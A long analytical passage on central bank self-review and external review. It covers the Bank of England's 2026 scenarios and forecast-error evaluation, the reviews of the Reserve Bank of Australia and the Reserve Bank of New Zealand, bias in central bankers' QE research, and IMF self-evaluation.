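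The tools have taken longer. Staff have used a version of COMPASS with a better treatment of energy since February 2025, and have built new software to evaluate forecasts. But in his June speech, *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026) still wanted a better model of the labour market and a new supporting model. Taylor, who joined the MPC in 2024, called the changes in communication only a small part of the progress needed.

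Bernanke's twelfth recommendation was to repair the tools first and change communication cautiously. The Bank has done something closer to the reverse, which is unsurprising because a committee can drop a chart in one meeting but a model takes years to rebuild. The Bank was still rebuilding its models when it left the central forecast out of its April 2026 report. The only other recent case was in May 2020, when it published a single illustrative scenario for the pandemic instead.

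### Three scenarios and no forecast

In February 2026 the Bank of England expected inflation to fall to about 2 percent from April onward. War in the Middle East then disrupted oil and gas supplies, and inflation was 3.3 percent in March. The April edition of the Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) contains three scenarios, none of them labelled central. They differ in their energy prices and in the strength of second-round effects, which are the further rises in wages and other prices as workers and firms respond to higher energy prices.

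| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price at its peak | $108 | $108, then a slower fall | $130 |
| Second-round effects | None | Modest | Strong and persistent |
| Inflation at its peak | 3.6% | 3.7% | 6.2% |
| Inflation in mid-2027 | 2.9% | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| Inflation in mid-2029 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

All three scenarios use the same interest-rate path from financial markets, which peaks at 4.2 percent. As a result, the MPC barely responds in Scenario C even as inflation passes 6 percent. Staff therefore also calculated the rate that simple policy rules would set in each scenario, and most of the rules gave a much higher rate in C.

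The minutes in the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, April 2026* (2026) give the members' views of the scenarios. The Governor, Andrew Bailey, put most weight on B and some on C. Dave Ramsden, a deputy governor, put equal weight on A and B but did not completely rule out C. Catherine Mann expected stronger second-round effects than the scenarios contained. Taylor leaned towards a path between A and one with the Bank's standard assumptions, which the Bank had not published. No member gave a percentage.

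### The argument inside the committee

Taylor published that missing path in his June speech as "Scenario T", for traditional. It combines the energy prices of Scenario A with the Bank's usual judgement about second-round effects, and it lies between A and B. His main argument was that every scenario departs from a baseline. Staff cannot describe energy prices as unusually high without one, so a central forecast exists whether or not the Bank prints it, and a mistake in it can spread to every scenario. He also warned that if the Bank doesn't say what it thinks is most likely, markets and commentators will do so instead.

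Taylor also pointed out that energy prices and second-round effects both become more severe between scenarios A and C, so readers can't tell how much of the extra inflation comes from each. He plotted all nine combinations of three settings for energy prices and three for second-round effects. Energy prices explained most of the differences in the first year, and second-round effects mattered mainly in the second and third. The MPC was waiting for evidence of second-round effects before deciding whether to raise rates, and on this calculation little of that evidence would appear within a year.

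But Taylor did not want the old central forecast back unchanged. He thinks its interest-rate assumption distorted it, in the following way.

1. Market interest rates include a risk premium, the extra return that investors want for bearing uncertainty. The market path can therefore be higher than the rates investors actually expect.
2. The Bank put the whole path into its forecast, which then assumed tighter policy than investors expected.
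3. Such tight policy would normally push inflation below 2 percent in the second and third years. The published forecasts nonetheless had inflation close to 2 percent, so they implied some extra demand from elsewhere.
4. Households and firms were supposed to provide it by spending and investing more, but they didn't.

Taylor partly blames this for a run of one-sided errors from February 2025 to February 2026, when the Bank kept lowering its inflation forecasts and raising its estimates of slack in the economy, though he acknowledges that data revisions also contributed. His argument supports his own votes for lower rates, but the Bank could test it by running the same forecasts on a different interest-rate path. He suggests a path generated by a model, like the one the Riksbank publishes.

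Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, usually wants higher rates than Taylor, but he also has doubts about the scenarios. He said in June that they encourage each member to look for their own scenario, which somewhat weakens the collective view that drives the decision. Megan Greene, who had voted with Pill for a rate rise that month, raised similar concerns. Since members who disagree about interest rates share this complaint, it probably doesn't stem from their views on policy. Former MPC members have defended the scenarios as suited to very uncertain times, according to Central Banking's *BoE's scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members*. A single forecast also hides any real disagreement among members from the public.

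The Bank restored the central forecast after one round without it. The July 2026 *Monetary Policy Report* has a central projection, again as a reasonable baseline, alongside a milder and an adverse scenario. The November report has a central projection with one scenario for higher inflation and another for weaker demand. This meets Taylor's main objection and keeps the scenarios.

This did not make the forecast hold up for longer. In July the Bank projected inflation of 3.2 percent for the end of 2026. Energy prices then rose sharply again, and by September inflation was 3.5 percent, 0.4 points above the July projection for that month. In November the Bank expected inflation of about 5 percent by mid-2027 and raised its interest rate to 4 percent. A central forecast that takes its energy prices from futures markets will be wrong whenever the war takes an unexpected turn. That is a good reason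 to publish scenarios alongside the forecast, but not to drop it.

### A decade of errors

Bernanke had asked staff to report large forecast errors and their causes, and in January 2026 the Bank of England published its first *Forecast Evaluation Report*. Staff scored the Bank's central forecasts of inflation, economic growth, wage growth and unemployment from February 2015 to August 2025 for accuracy against rival forecasts that used only the data available at the time. They released their data and code, so outsiders can repeat the tests or test other forecasting methods, such as the one Castle and colleagues proposed.

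The table gives their results for forecasts one year ahead, in percentage points. A positive bias means that forecasts were too low.

| | RMSE, 2015–19 | RMSE, 2022–25 | Bias, 2015–19 | Bias, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.6 | 3.7 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Economic growth | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Wage growth | 0.9 | 3.1 | −0.5 | +2.7 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

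The inflation errors are the largest, but the unemployment errors may reveal more about the Bank's methods. The Bank forecast too much unemployment before and after the pandemic. Its evaluation office had found the same bias in 2015, so staff knew about the problem for a decade without fixing it. Unemployment has been higher than forecast only since late 2024.

The Bank's forecasts for wage growth were too high before the pandemic and much too low after 2022, although unemployment was lower than forecast in both periods. If the Bank had only underestimated demand before the pandemic, wage growth would have been higher than forecast. The pre-pandemic errors therefore suggest that the Bank had the relationship between unemployment and wages wrong, or had overestimated something else that drives wages. Staff point to productivity, which the Bank persistently expected to grow faster than it did.

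Staff also ran eight efficiency tests on each variable. At the 5 percent significance level, the inflation forecasts failed one and the unemployment forecasts failed seven. Other tests, by Kanngiesser and Willems, suggest that the Bank underestimated how strongly wages feed into prices and how much low unemployment raises inflation. They also suggest that it underestimated the effect of interest rates, an error that would partly offset the other two. These results are sensitive to the choice of period.

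### What a tie with the benchmarks can show

The Bank of England concluded that none of the rival forecasts would have outperformed its own over the decade, and that much of the deterioration in accuracy since the pandemic therefore reflected a more volatile economy rather than faults in its approach. The table gives the relative RMSE for inflation, where a figure above 1 means the Bank was more accurate than the rival.

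| Rival | Current quarter | One year ahead | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model using only past inflation | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Statistical model with 20 variables | 5.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| COMPASS without judgement | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Outside forecasters | n/a | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In a separate evaluation, Coroneo also found that the Bank's inflation forecasts beat common statistical benchmarks and were about as accurate as those of professional forecasters. So the Bank had no obviously better forecast to use instead, though this does not show that its methods were sound.

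At the two-year horizon, which matters most for setting interest rates, the Bank's inflation forecasts were no more accurate than those from a formula that uses only past inflation. The COMPASS model alone did slightly better than the Bank, though the comparison is a little unfair to the Bank because staff used the version of COMPASS that they had improved after the energy shock.

The comparison models may also have shared the Bank's mistakes. Staff gave COMPASS and the larger statistical model the same assumed paths for energy prices and interest rates that the Bank had used. They estimated both statistical models on data that began in 1997, after which inflation was mostly low and stable. A model estimated only on such years will tend to predict that inflation soon returns to normal, as the Bank did. In 2022–25, two-year-ahead forecasts from the model using only past inflation were too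 low by 3.9 percentage points, the same as the Bank's. Staff take this as a sign that large shocks pushed all the forecast errors in the same direction, but we would also expect this result if all the forecasts were based on experience of the same quiet period.

A single surge in inflation also dominates the comparison, because the Bank's typical squared error one year ahead was about 38 times as large in 2022–25 as in 2015–19. The unemployment results show why a good average is limited evidence. For forecasts up to a year ahead, a simple model using only past unemployment was more accurate than the Bank. This was partly because the government kept extending the furlough scheme, but the Bank also made fairly large errors at other times.

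### The peak of 2022 and what followed

Inflation reached 11.1 percent in October 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the Bank's forecasts from mid-2021. Staff tried to explain the largest quarterly error in the August 2021 forecast, which was 8.2 percentage points.

About 4 points of the error, or half, came from energy. In the third quarter of 2022, gas cost more than four times what the forecast had assumed. Abiry and colleagues attribute a larger share, over two-thirds, to all the conditioning assumptions, including energy. Taylor thinks it strange to call the energy part of the error a failure, since markets did not foresee those prices either.

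Staff attributed most of the rest to foreign exporters' prices, as supply chains struggled to meet demand after the pandemic. Under the Bank's standard assumptions, these prices added almost 1 point to the error. Staff then added another 2 points because British consumer prices had responded to export prices faster and more strongly than usual. They estimated these 2 points afterwards, by examining which prices had risen.

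The Bank calls the whole 3 points a global factor, but only the first part is a surprise about what happened abroad. The second is about how British prices responded to it, which the Bank's models are supposed to describe. Those models are linear, so in them a cost increase ten times as large has ten times the effect. But a firm that absorbs a small increase may pass on a large one immediately, especially if its competitors face the same costs. Leaving this out is a fault in the models, though the effect would have been hard to estimate in 2021, after years without a comparable shock.

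That leaves about 1 point, although the pieces come from different models and do not add up exactly. The true remainder is probably larger, because the Bank held inflation down by raising its rate 5.15 points, when markets had expected a rise of 0.45.

The assumptions explain much less of the forecast errors after the peak. The Bank's two-year-ahead forecasts made since August 2021 were too low by an average of nearly 2 percentage points for inflation and nearly 3 for wage growth. Energy prices fell faster than the forecasts of late 2021 and 2022 had assumed, which should have made inflation lower than forecast, so energy cannot explain these errors.

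Staff think second-round effects were probably a large part of the explanation. A British version of Bernanke and Blanchard's model suggests these effects added nearly 1 percentage point to inflation in late 2023. The MPC had already raised its forecasts by hand to allow for them. This made the errors smaller, but the forecasts were still too low. Workers may also have become less willing to accept wage rises below inflation, or firms may have changed how they set prices. Staff could not say how much of the change would last.

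The Bank therefore entered the 2026 energy shock unsure about the mechanism that separates Scenario A from Scenario C. Drawing on what they had learnt, staff based the second-round effects in Scenario B on the Bernanke–Blanchard model and, for Scenario C, adjusted COMPASS to give more weight to people's recent experience of high inflation. By November they had found only limited evidence of second-round effects, but most of the rise in energy bills was still to come.

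### How to score a scenario

Staff could evaluate ten years of forecasts because each gave one figure for every quarter. They did not evaluate the fan charts, the only part of the old forecasts that gave probabilities. Future reviewers will have even less to evaluate in the April 2026 report, which gives a single inflation projection for the first six months, consistent with both scenarios A and B, and only the three scenarios after that. The Bank later reported that inflation in June was 0.4 percentage points below the single projection.

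If inflation reaches 5 percent in mid-2027, as the Bank expected in November, it will be much closer to the 5.6 percent in Scenario C than to the 3.2 percent in Scenario B. But if second-round effects are still weak, Scenario C's figure will have been close partly for the wrong reason.

A reviewer could rerun Scenario C with the actual energy prices to test its account of second-round effects. To judge whether the MPC had chosen useful scenarios or taken the dangerous one seriously enough, the reviewer would also need to know how likely the members thought each scenario was.

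Brignone, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Making scenarios add up*, describe a method that Bank staff have adapted for estimating such weights. They began with a survey in which British firms gave probabilities for inflation a year ahead. They then turned each April scenario into a range of outcomes around its path, and calculated which mixture of the three best matched the firms' answers. That mixture gave nearly two-thirds of the weight to B, one-third to C and almost none to A. It covered 99 percent of the risks that firms saw in the middle of the range, compared with less than 90 percent when C was left out.

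These weights describe what firms believed. The MPC may reasonably disagree with them, but its members describe their own weights too vaguely to show by how much. On the April figures for mid-2027, the firms' weights imply average inflation of about 4.0 percent, while an equal split between A and B implies just over 3 percent. "Most weight on B and some on C" could mean 90 percent on B and 10 percent on C, for an average of 3.4 percent, or 60 and 40, for an average of 4.2 percent. Those averages could justify quite different interest rates.

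Taylor has suggested publishing probabilities with the scenarios. A reviewer could then use the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened, counting 1 for the scenario that occurred and 0 for the others. Say that one member gives A, B and C probabilities of 45, 45 and 10 percent, another gives them 10, 55 and 35 percent, and the outcome is closest to C:

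first member: 0.45² + 0.45² + (1 − 0.10)² = 1.22

second member: 0.10² + 0.55² + (1 − 0.35)² = 0.74

The lower score is better. One result could easily be luck, but members who did this four times a year would build a record, even if overlap between the forecasts made it less informative than it looked.

Deciding which scenario occurred is difficult because the economy will usually end up somewhere between them. Members could avoid this problem by giving probabilities for ranges of inflation, such as 2 to 4 percent and 4 to 6 percent, and using the scenarios to explain how inflation might reach each range.

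Bernanke would probably object that such numbers are falsely precise, as he did with the fan charts. Some of the members' probabilities would be little more than guesses, but a published record would show which members guess badly. Staff already had a rough probability for one part of Scenario C, its energy prices. The April report says only that these prices lie in the upper tail of what option prices implied. Taylor revealed in June that staff had set them at roughly the 95th percentile, meaning traders saw about a 5 percent chance of prices at least that high.

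## Reviews ordered by governments or by law in Australia and New Zealand

The Bank of England's own board set the terms of Bernanke's review and told him to look forward rather than assess past decisions. The central banks of Australia and New Zealand have faced reviews that they could not limit in this way. In 2022 Australia's government appointed a panel to examine how the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) was run as well as what it had done. In New Zealand the law requires the central bank to review its own policy, and the finance minister later ordered outsiders to review the same decisions.

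### What the Reserve Bank of Australia admitted

The RBA had started by reviewing itself. In March 2020 it set a target of about 0.25 percent for the yield, or interest rate, on three-year government bonds, and in November it lowered the target to about 0.1 percent, according to Central Banking's *Exit from bond yield target was ‘disorderly’, admits RBA*. It was prepared to buy as many bonds as it needed to meet the target. The target reinforced its forward guidance. By early 2021, that guidance was that the RBA did not expect to raise its main interest rate before 2024.

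A three-year yield is roughly the average short-term rate that investors expect over those three years. If they expect 0.1 percent throughout, the central bank has to buy very few bonds to hold the yield at that level. Suppose good economic news leads them to expect 0.1 percent in the first year, 0.6 in the second and 1.4 in the third. The average is now 0.7 percent, so few investors want a bond that yields 0.1 percent. The central bank has to buy nearly every bond on offer or give up the target.

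The Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) gave up its yield target in November 2021. In its *Review of the Yield Target* (2022), the bank acknowledged that market rates of similar maturity had by then moved well away from the target rate, so the policy was helping borrowers less. It also called the exit "disorderly" and admitted to "some reputational damage" (reported in Djurdjevic, 2022, *RBA admits handling of the yield curve caused 'reputational damage'*).

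The Reserve Bank of Australia's board agreed to strengthen the way it considers the full range of scenarios, according to investingLive. This was the most useful lesson, because the yield target was likely to fail only if the economy recovered faster than the bank expected. The Federal Reserve made a similar mistake with its guidance of September 2020. According to minutes from the Reserve Bank of Australia (2022), the yield target could also have led people to think that the board's decisions depended on the calendar, when they depended on the economy.

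Two more self-reviews followed that year. In the first, the RBA estimated that its main bond-buying programme, worth A$281 billion, had lowered longer-term yields by about 0.3 percentage points. Losses on its bonds had exceeded its capital, and it said it would buy bonds on this scale again only in extreme circumstances. The second review covered its forward guidance. The RBA had raised its rate in May 2022, about two years earlier than many borrowers expected, and it conceded that people had paid more attention to the date in its guidance than to the conditions attached.

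These reviews were fairly frank about the tools, but they did not examine whether the board that approved them was equipped to question the tools, and a board is poorly placed to judge this about itself.

### The Australian government's panel

Australian Treasurer Jim Chalmers launched the government's review of the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) in July 2022. Its terms covered the inflation target and the bank's tools, board structure, accountability and culture, according to AFR's *Wide-ranging review to scrutinise under-fire Reserve Bank* (2022). He appointed a panel of Carolyn Wilkins, a Canadian central banker; Renée Fry-McKibbin, an economist at the Australian National University; and Gordon de Brouwer, a former senior Treasury official. The panel's report, known as the RBA Review (2023), was the first independent and comprehensive review since Australia adopted its current approach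 to monetary policy in the 1990s.

The panel took public submissions, interviewed and surveyed staff, and commissioned papers from outside experts. One paper, on RBA policy near the lower bound, was by Athanasios Orphanides, a former governor of Cyprus's central bank who later also reviewed New Zealand's policy.

The RBA's board then had nine members: the governor, the deputy governor, the head of the Treasury and six part-time outsiders, most of them from business. The board set interest rates and oversaw the running of the bank. The panel found that the outsiders had too little time and specialist knowledge to test the governor's recommendation properly. It also found that the bank's hierarchical culture discouraged staff from challenging their superiors. The IMF's evaluators had found much the same at the IMF.

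The panel made 51 recommendations, and the government agreed to them in principle. The table gives some of the main ones.

| Subject | Recommendation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Boards | Separate the board that sets interest rates from the one that runs the bank, and appoint more experts | Parliament passed the law in November 2024, and the new boards took over in March 2025 |
| Meetings | Hold eight longer meetings a year instead of eleven, each followed by a press conference | The RBA did this from 2024 |
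| Votes | Publish the number of votes on each side, without names | The new board began doing so in 2025 |
| Government override | Abolish the treasurer's power to overrule the bank | Parliament kept a version of the power |

The RBA did not have the authority to make most of these changes itself. A central bank can decide to hold press conferences, but it cannot replace its board or change the law that governs it.

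The same power made the reform contentious. The opposition withdrew its support, fearing that the government would fill the new board with its own choices, and the law passed with the Greens' votes. But most of the old board's outside members moved to the new monetary policy board. One of the two newcomers was Fry-McKibbin, who was well qualified, but the next reviewers will have to judge a board that she helped to design and sits on.

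The clearest effect so far is that the public can see when board members disagree. In July 2025 the board voted six to three to leave its interest rate unchanged, when most investors had expected a cut. Under the old rules, nobody outside would have known about the split. But because the votes are anonymous, a later reviewer can't check whose judgement was better. The board has existed for less than two years, too short a time to tell whether it makes better decisions than its predecessor.

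New Zealand's experience is a reason for caution. Its central bank has had a monetary policy committee with outside members since 2019. According to *Once over fairly lightly*, a post on the blog Croaking Cassandra by the former Reserve Bank official Michael Reddell, the committee did not record any dissents during the pandemic. But the bank's own executives had to form a majority on that committee, whereas outsiders have the majority in Australia. Reddell also says the New Zealand bank's leaders had kept experts out of the external seats.

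### New Zealand's statutory review

A 2018 law requires the Reserve Bank of New Zealand to publish a comprehensive report on its monetary policy at least every five years, according to the bank's *Our response to the 2022 monetary policy review*. The law leaves the bank to write the report itself. The first report, from November 2022, covered 2017 to 2022. Staff wrote it, with contributions from the policy committee and the bank's board.

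Lawrence Schembri, a former deputy governor of the Bank of Canada, and Warwick McKibbin, an Australian economist, commented on the report as outsiders. New Zealand's Treasury (2026) released documents that set out their terms. The Reserve Bank wanted their opinion of its report and said it was "not seeking a separate review of monetary policy". They were to get a final draft of 50 to 80 pages by 19 August and reply by 16 September. The bank also agreed to record in writing how it had responded to their comments. This gave them some influence over the text, though they had no say in the questions it addressed.

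Both outsiders were complimentary. The launch transcript in the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Review and Assessment of the Formulation and Implementation of Monetary Policy (RAFIMP)* (2022) quotes McKibbin's view that the bank had responded better to the crisis than many other central banks. But a journalist pointed out that McKibbin had also called the bank's purchases of more than NZ$50 billion of bonds excessive, and that the bank's own report contained no criticism as strong. Adrian Orr, the governor, replied that this was McKibbin's opinion. The bank did publish both outsiders' comments in full, so readers could find the disagreement.

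The report concluded that the central bank had been right to cut rates early in the pandemic but, in hindsight, could have tightened policy earlier in 2021. The central bank had underestimated how well government support, especially wage subsidies, would protect the economy. The report listed nine areas for improvement, including better analysis of supply shocks and more caution about forward guidance when the outlook is uncertain. ANZ Research's *RBNZ Formulation and Implementation of Monetary Policy Review* (2022), from a large commercial bank, called the result a "pass" with room for improvement.

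The NZ Herald reported that Nicola Willis, then the opposition's finance spokesperson, criticised the bank's "marking of its own homework". She complained that the report hinted at mistakes without saying whether the bank could have avoided them or who was responsible. Neil Quigley, who chaired the bank's board, answered that the bank should assess itself and had published enough information for others to judge for themselves. This defends the report fairly but doesn't answer her point about responsibility. The government had announced Orr's reappointment for another five years three days before the report came out, so the public could not use the report to judge whether he deserved a second term.

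### What earlier tightening would have achieved

At the launch Paul Conway, the bank's chief economist, estimated that if the committee had known what was coming and tightened policy earlier in 2021, inflation in late 2022 would probably have had "a 6 in front of it instead of a 7". He also estimated that the committee would have had to raise its interest rate to almost 7 percent during the pandemic to keep inflation inside the target band of 1 to 3 percent, which he called implausible.

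Inflation was 7.2 percent at the time. If earlier tightening had lowered it to 6.5 percent, for example, that would have removed only a sixth of the excess over the top of the band. This is consistent with American estimates that an earlier start would have reduced inflation only somewhat. But the figure for late 2022 leaves out much of the benefit, because interest rates take a year or two to have their full effect. An earlier start might also have made later tightening less abrupt.

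The second estimate is less informative, because hardly anyone thought that the bank should have kept inflation below 3 percent throughout. Reddell makes this objection to a similar exercise that the bank published in 2025. In that simulation, the bank started tightening in late February 2021 and tried to keep inflation at or below 3 percent throughout, which greatly harmed the economy. Actual inflation passed 3 percent in the quarter centred on mid-May, less than three months after the assumed start, and nobody believes that interest rates work so quickly. The exercise shows that an extreme policy would have been harmful, but it provides little evidence about a moderate one.

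According to Dann's *Covid response* (2025), the bank went a little further in September 2025 and accepted that more aggressive tightening might have reduced inflation sooner.

### A second verdict on the same decisions

In February 2026 Willis, by then finance minister, commissioned an independent review of the decisions made from 2020 to 2022. Coughlan (2026) noted that both phases of the government's public inquiry into the pandemic had left out monetary policy. According to the National Party's copy of the announcement, *Independent review of Covid-19 monetary policy* (2026), the review would focus on the policy committee's decisions and the bank's supporting analysis. Willis appointed Orphanides and David Archer, a former assistant governor of the bank, and published their report on 22 September 2026.

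The table compares their conclusions with those of 2022. It draws on ANZ Research, the NZ Herald, 1News' *Reserve Bank too slow to lift rates in Covid boom* (2026) and Farrar's *What the Reserve Bank got wrong and right with the Covid-19 response* (2026).

| Question | Bank's report, 2022 | Independent review, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Was the first response right? | Yes, largely | Yes, "praiseworthy" |
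| Did the bank tighten too late? | It could have started earlier in 2021, but this would not have fully offset later shocks | Yes, policy took a full year to adjust to the recovery and helped cause a costly boom and bust |
| Was it ready for rates near zero? | It should keep its tools, including negative rates, ready for use | No, neither it nor the commercial banks had prepared well enough |
| Did its employment goal matter? | The employment and inflation goals had not conflicted | Yes, it steered the committee away from price stability |

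The two reports agree about the early response and the direction of the later mistake, but differ mainly in how much harm they attribute to that mistake. The independent reviewers were blunter, writing that the economy "overheated to an historically extreme degree", but they found no failure that the bank had hidden.

Their finding about the employment goal is the least well supported. A Labour government had added the goal to the law in 2018, and Willis's government had already removed it in 2023. Reddell found no analysis in the report showing that the goal had changed any decision. Until mid-2021 the bank mostly forecast low inflation and high unemployment, so a committee concerned only with inflation would also have kept rates low. The goal might still have made members slower to believe the signs of overheating, as critics of the Federal Reserve have argued about its employment language,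 but showing this would require evidence from the committee's papers or its members.

The forecasts also weaken the reviewers' praise of the early response. The reviewers judged policy in 2020 reasonable given the forecasts the committee was using, but Reddell points out that the committee was responsible for those forecasts. Svensson's *ex ante* test has the same weakness when the forecasts are bad. Private forecasters had made similar predictions, but the reviewers largely discounted them because outsiders may follow the central bank's lead.

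Reddell worked with Archer for years and is a fellow trustee of the bank's pension scheme, yet he thought the report was too lenient on the committee. The report didn't name the members in its main text or examine how Orr treated people who disagreed with him. The reviewers openly disagreed once, in a footnote rejecting a statement about the committee's deliberations, but they didn't give the evidence for either side.

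The bank's board chair welcomed the findings, and its governor, Anna Breman, said they would help inform future work (Reserve Bank of New Zealand, *Reserve Bank welcomes findings of independent review of Covid-19 monetary policy*, 2026). Breman had taken over in December 2025, so, like Strauss-Kahn at the IMF in 2011, she was responding to criticism of her predecessors.

### How a government can steer a review

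The review came out six weeks before a general election, and Labour questioned the motive. Dexter's *Reserve Bank review was originally due to be finished by March* reports Willis's explanation that finding the right reviewers had taken a long time. Official documents released later support her account, and Reddell, who knew both reviewers' work, thought the accusation of a political plot was nonsense. The reviewers also praised the bank's early response, which makes it unlikely that they simply wrote what the government wanted.

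But a minister can shape a review without influencing the reviewers' opinions. Willis's terms of reference covered the committee's decisions but not the bank's board, the Treasury or the finance minister, who were supposed to hold the committee to account. They also set a page limit. The reviewers spoke mainly to economists and did not invite public submissions, although Svensson had done so when he reviewed New Zealand's monetary policy in 2001. The Treasury (2026) had left one prominent critic of the bank, the economist Arthur Grimes, off its long list of possible reviewers because he might appear biased. This protected the review's reputation, but excluding people because they criticised a decision at the time also excludes some who were right about it.

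Willis told the bank to report publicly on its response, but she did not commit to reporting publicly on the response to the recommendations addressed to politicians. One of these concerned the minister's power to direct how much capital the bank must hold. The reviewers thought this power could stop the bank from taking large financial risks in a crisis. Willis asked the Treasury for further advice. Reddell hopes that ministers will keep a say, because taxpayers bear any losses on bond purchases. The government has to decide how much of its own power to give up, as Australia's government had to decide about its power to overrule the RBA.

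The next statutory report is due in 2027, according to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Strong Progress Made On Post-COVID-19 Recommendations For Monetary Policy*. New Zealand could keep that fixed schedule but require outsiders to write the report, and have a committee of several parties choose them and agree their terms. The bank would then no longer assess itself, and a minister would find it harder to choose the questions or the date. The committee could not change the law on its own, but some of its members could propose changes in Parliament.

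## Whether self-reviews are candid and whether their recommendations are carried out

Having outsiders write New Zealand's next report would be worthwhile only if central banks judge themselves more kindly than outsiders do and somebody acts on the outsiders' findings. New Zealand's central bank did describe its mistakes more mildly than the outsiders did, but one pair of reports is not enough to tell whether that is typical. Economists have studied one central bank policy often enough to allow a larger comparison.

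### Central bankers' research on bond purchases

Central banks use large-scale bond buying, also called quantitative easing, to try to raise output and inflation. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) collected 54 studies by 116 economists of such purchases and similar policies in the United States, Britain and the euro area. It recorded each study's main estimate of the peak effect and rescaled it to purchases worth 1 percent of a year's output.

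| Average across studies | At least one central bank author | No central bank author |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in output | 1.75% | 1.00% |
| Rise in output, rescaled | 0.28% | 0.11% |
| Rise in prices, rescaled | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| Share finding a statistically significant effect on output | 100% | 50% |

Both groups found that the purchases worked, but central bankers found that they worked much better. Central bankers also used more favourable adjectives in their summaries.

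Fabo and colleagues then looked up the central bank authors' later careers. Authors who reported larger effects on output tended to advance further. An estimate one standard deviation higher was associated with a gain of more than half a rank, where a full rank is the step from economist to senior economist. This evidence is fragile. It covers 33 cases involving 27 people and leaves out authors with no recorded job change within five years. When they included those authors, the relationship was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because many of the online CVs were out of date. They also found no significant link between careers and estimated effects on inflation, although managers who rewarded good news about output would presumably have welcomed good news about inflation too.

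Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, is a useful contrast because its leaders publicly opposed the European Central Bank's asset purchases. Bundesbank researchers found smaller effects on output than academics did, as one would expect if researchers lean towards their managers' views. But only two Bundesbank papers estimated that effect.

Managers have the opportunity to influence research. Of 24 central banks that answered a survey, 14 said managers often or always reviewed papers before release, and eight said the bank's board had to approve papers at least sometimes. But managers may only improve the papers they review, and the survey could not show how often they did anything else.

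The gap has several possible innocent explanations. Central bankers may know more about their own policies, but their papers appeared in journals of similar standing to the academics' papers, and the gap was about as large among published papers alone. Central bankers also use models like the Bank of England's COMPASS more often, but the gap remained after allowing for the type of model. People who believe that policy is powerful may also be more likely to join a central bank. Fabo and colleagues had no evidence for or against this, and they could not rule out that the academics were the biased group, because nobody knows the true effect.

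They also found no sign that researchers judged their own bank's purchases more favorably than another bank's, though few studies covered more than one country. This counts against the suspicion that researchers defend their employer's record. Shared beliefs across central banks would explain it better, although a Federal Reserve economist might also welcome good news about British purchases because the Fed had made similar ones.

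Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, questioned whether there was much of a gap to explain. Weale is a former member of the Bank of England's MPC, and the two had published their own estimates of the effects of bond purchases. When they used methods that give less weight to extreme results, the gap shrank by more than half and could have been due to chance. The gap is also smaller when measured by medians. In the rescaled output figures, the two groups' averages differ by 0.17 percentage points, but their medians differ by only 0.08.

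In a 2023 reply, Fabo and colleagues saw no reason to play down the extreme results, since most came from influential papers in respectable journals. That defence is weak, because they had found that studies reporting larger effects on output were more likely to be published. The typical central bank study is probably somewhat more favourable than the typical academic one, but a few very favourable studies account for much of the difference between the two groups' averages.

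### How frankly IMF staff assess their own loans

In 2015 the IMF's evaluation office examined how IMF staff routinely judged their own work. Lamdany and Stedman (2015), in *Self-Evaluation at the IMF*, found that staff did plenty of competent self-evaluation, but that the IMF had no policy on what they had to evaluate and nobody in charge of self-evaluation.

IMF staff had to assess a lending programme afterwards only if it was exceptionally large or if the country had spent at least seven of the past ten years in IMF programmes. These assessments covered about half of the programmes approved from 1999 to 2012, and three-quarters of the money. The evaluators rated most of the assessments adequate or better and singled out a few, including the 2013 report on Greece, as particularly candid. Staff were better at describing what had gone wrong than at explaining why. Only a fifth of the assessments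 drew explicit lessons for IMF lending in general.

Most members of an assessment team came from outside the department that had run the programme, but that department reviewed the draft. Some junior team leaders told the evaluators that they worried about criticising a mission chief who could later affect their promotion. Assessments led by senior staff were better and contained clearer lessons, but the IMF often chose junior staff to lead them, apparently to give them the experience they needed for promotion.

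The evaluators checked 15 programmes for countries that had borrowed again and found that the designers had taken account of those countries' earlier assessments. But most staff read only the assessments of countries they worked on, plus a few famous ones such as Greece, so lessons from one country did little to prevent the same mistake in others.

In April 2015 the IMF decided to stop the separate assessments for long-term borrowers, a change it expected to save $200,000 to $300,000 in 2016. Instead, the team working on a country would assess the previous programme when the government asked for a new one. The evaluators warned that this would make the assessments less frank.

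The IMF's evaluation office recommended that staff assess every programme. *Building the Fund's Culture of Learning through Independent Evaluation* (Schwartz 2015), written by the office's director at the time, says the Executive Board broadly endorsed the office's report. Management had opposed this recommendation because of the cost, and argued that the regular reviews during a programme already looked back at what had happened. The office replied that those reviews mostly checked whether the borrower had met its conditions and did little to assess the IMF's own performance. The office had the better argument, because reviewers can find that a government missed its budget target without asking whether the IMF's growth forecast had made the target unrealistic.

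### How the IMF tracks its promises

The IMF has a more formal system for following up independent evaluations. Management writes an implementation plan that sets out specific actions and target dates for each recommendation the Board has endorsed. Each year, the IMF's internal auditors check which actions staff have completed and report to the Board. Until 2014, the department that coordinates the plans also wrote these progress reports.

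According to the IMF's *Fifteenth Periodic Monitoring Report on the Status of Management Implementation Plans* (2025), staff completed 24 of 48 outstanding actions over the year, or 50 percent, compared with an average of 35 percent in the previous seven rounds. Of the other 24, 16 were overdue. One of the plans the IMF retired had been written in response to a 2013 evaluation.

These figures show only whether staff did what they had planned, because the auditors do not assess whether the actions solved the problem. For example, staff completed four actions, three of them on working with the World Bank, by publishing one paper, which concluded that the existing arrangements broadly worked well. Six of the overdue actions were waiting for a single guidance note, so publishing it would raise the completion rate sharply. The IMF also introduced a measure of how long mission chiefs and country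 teams stay in their posts, but the evaluation office doubted that this would give countries enough continuity, and most Board members shared that concern.

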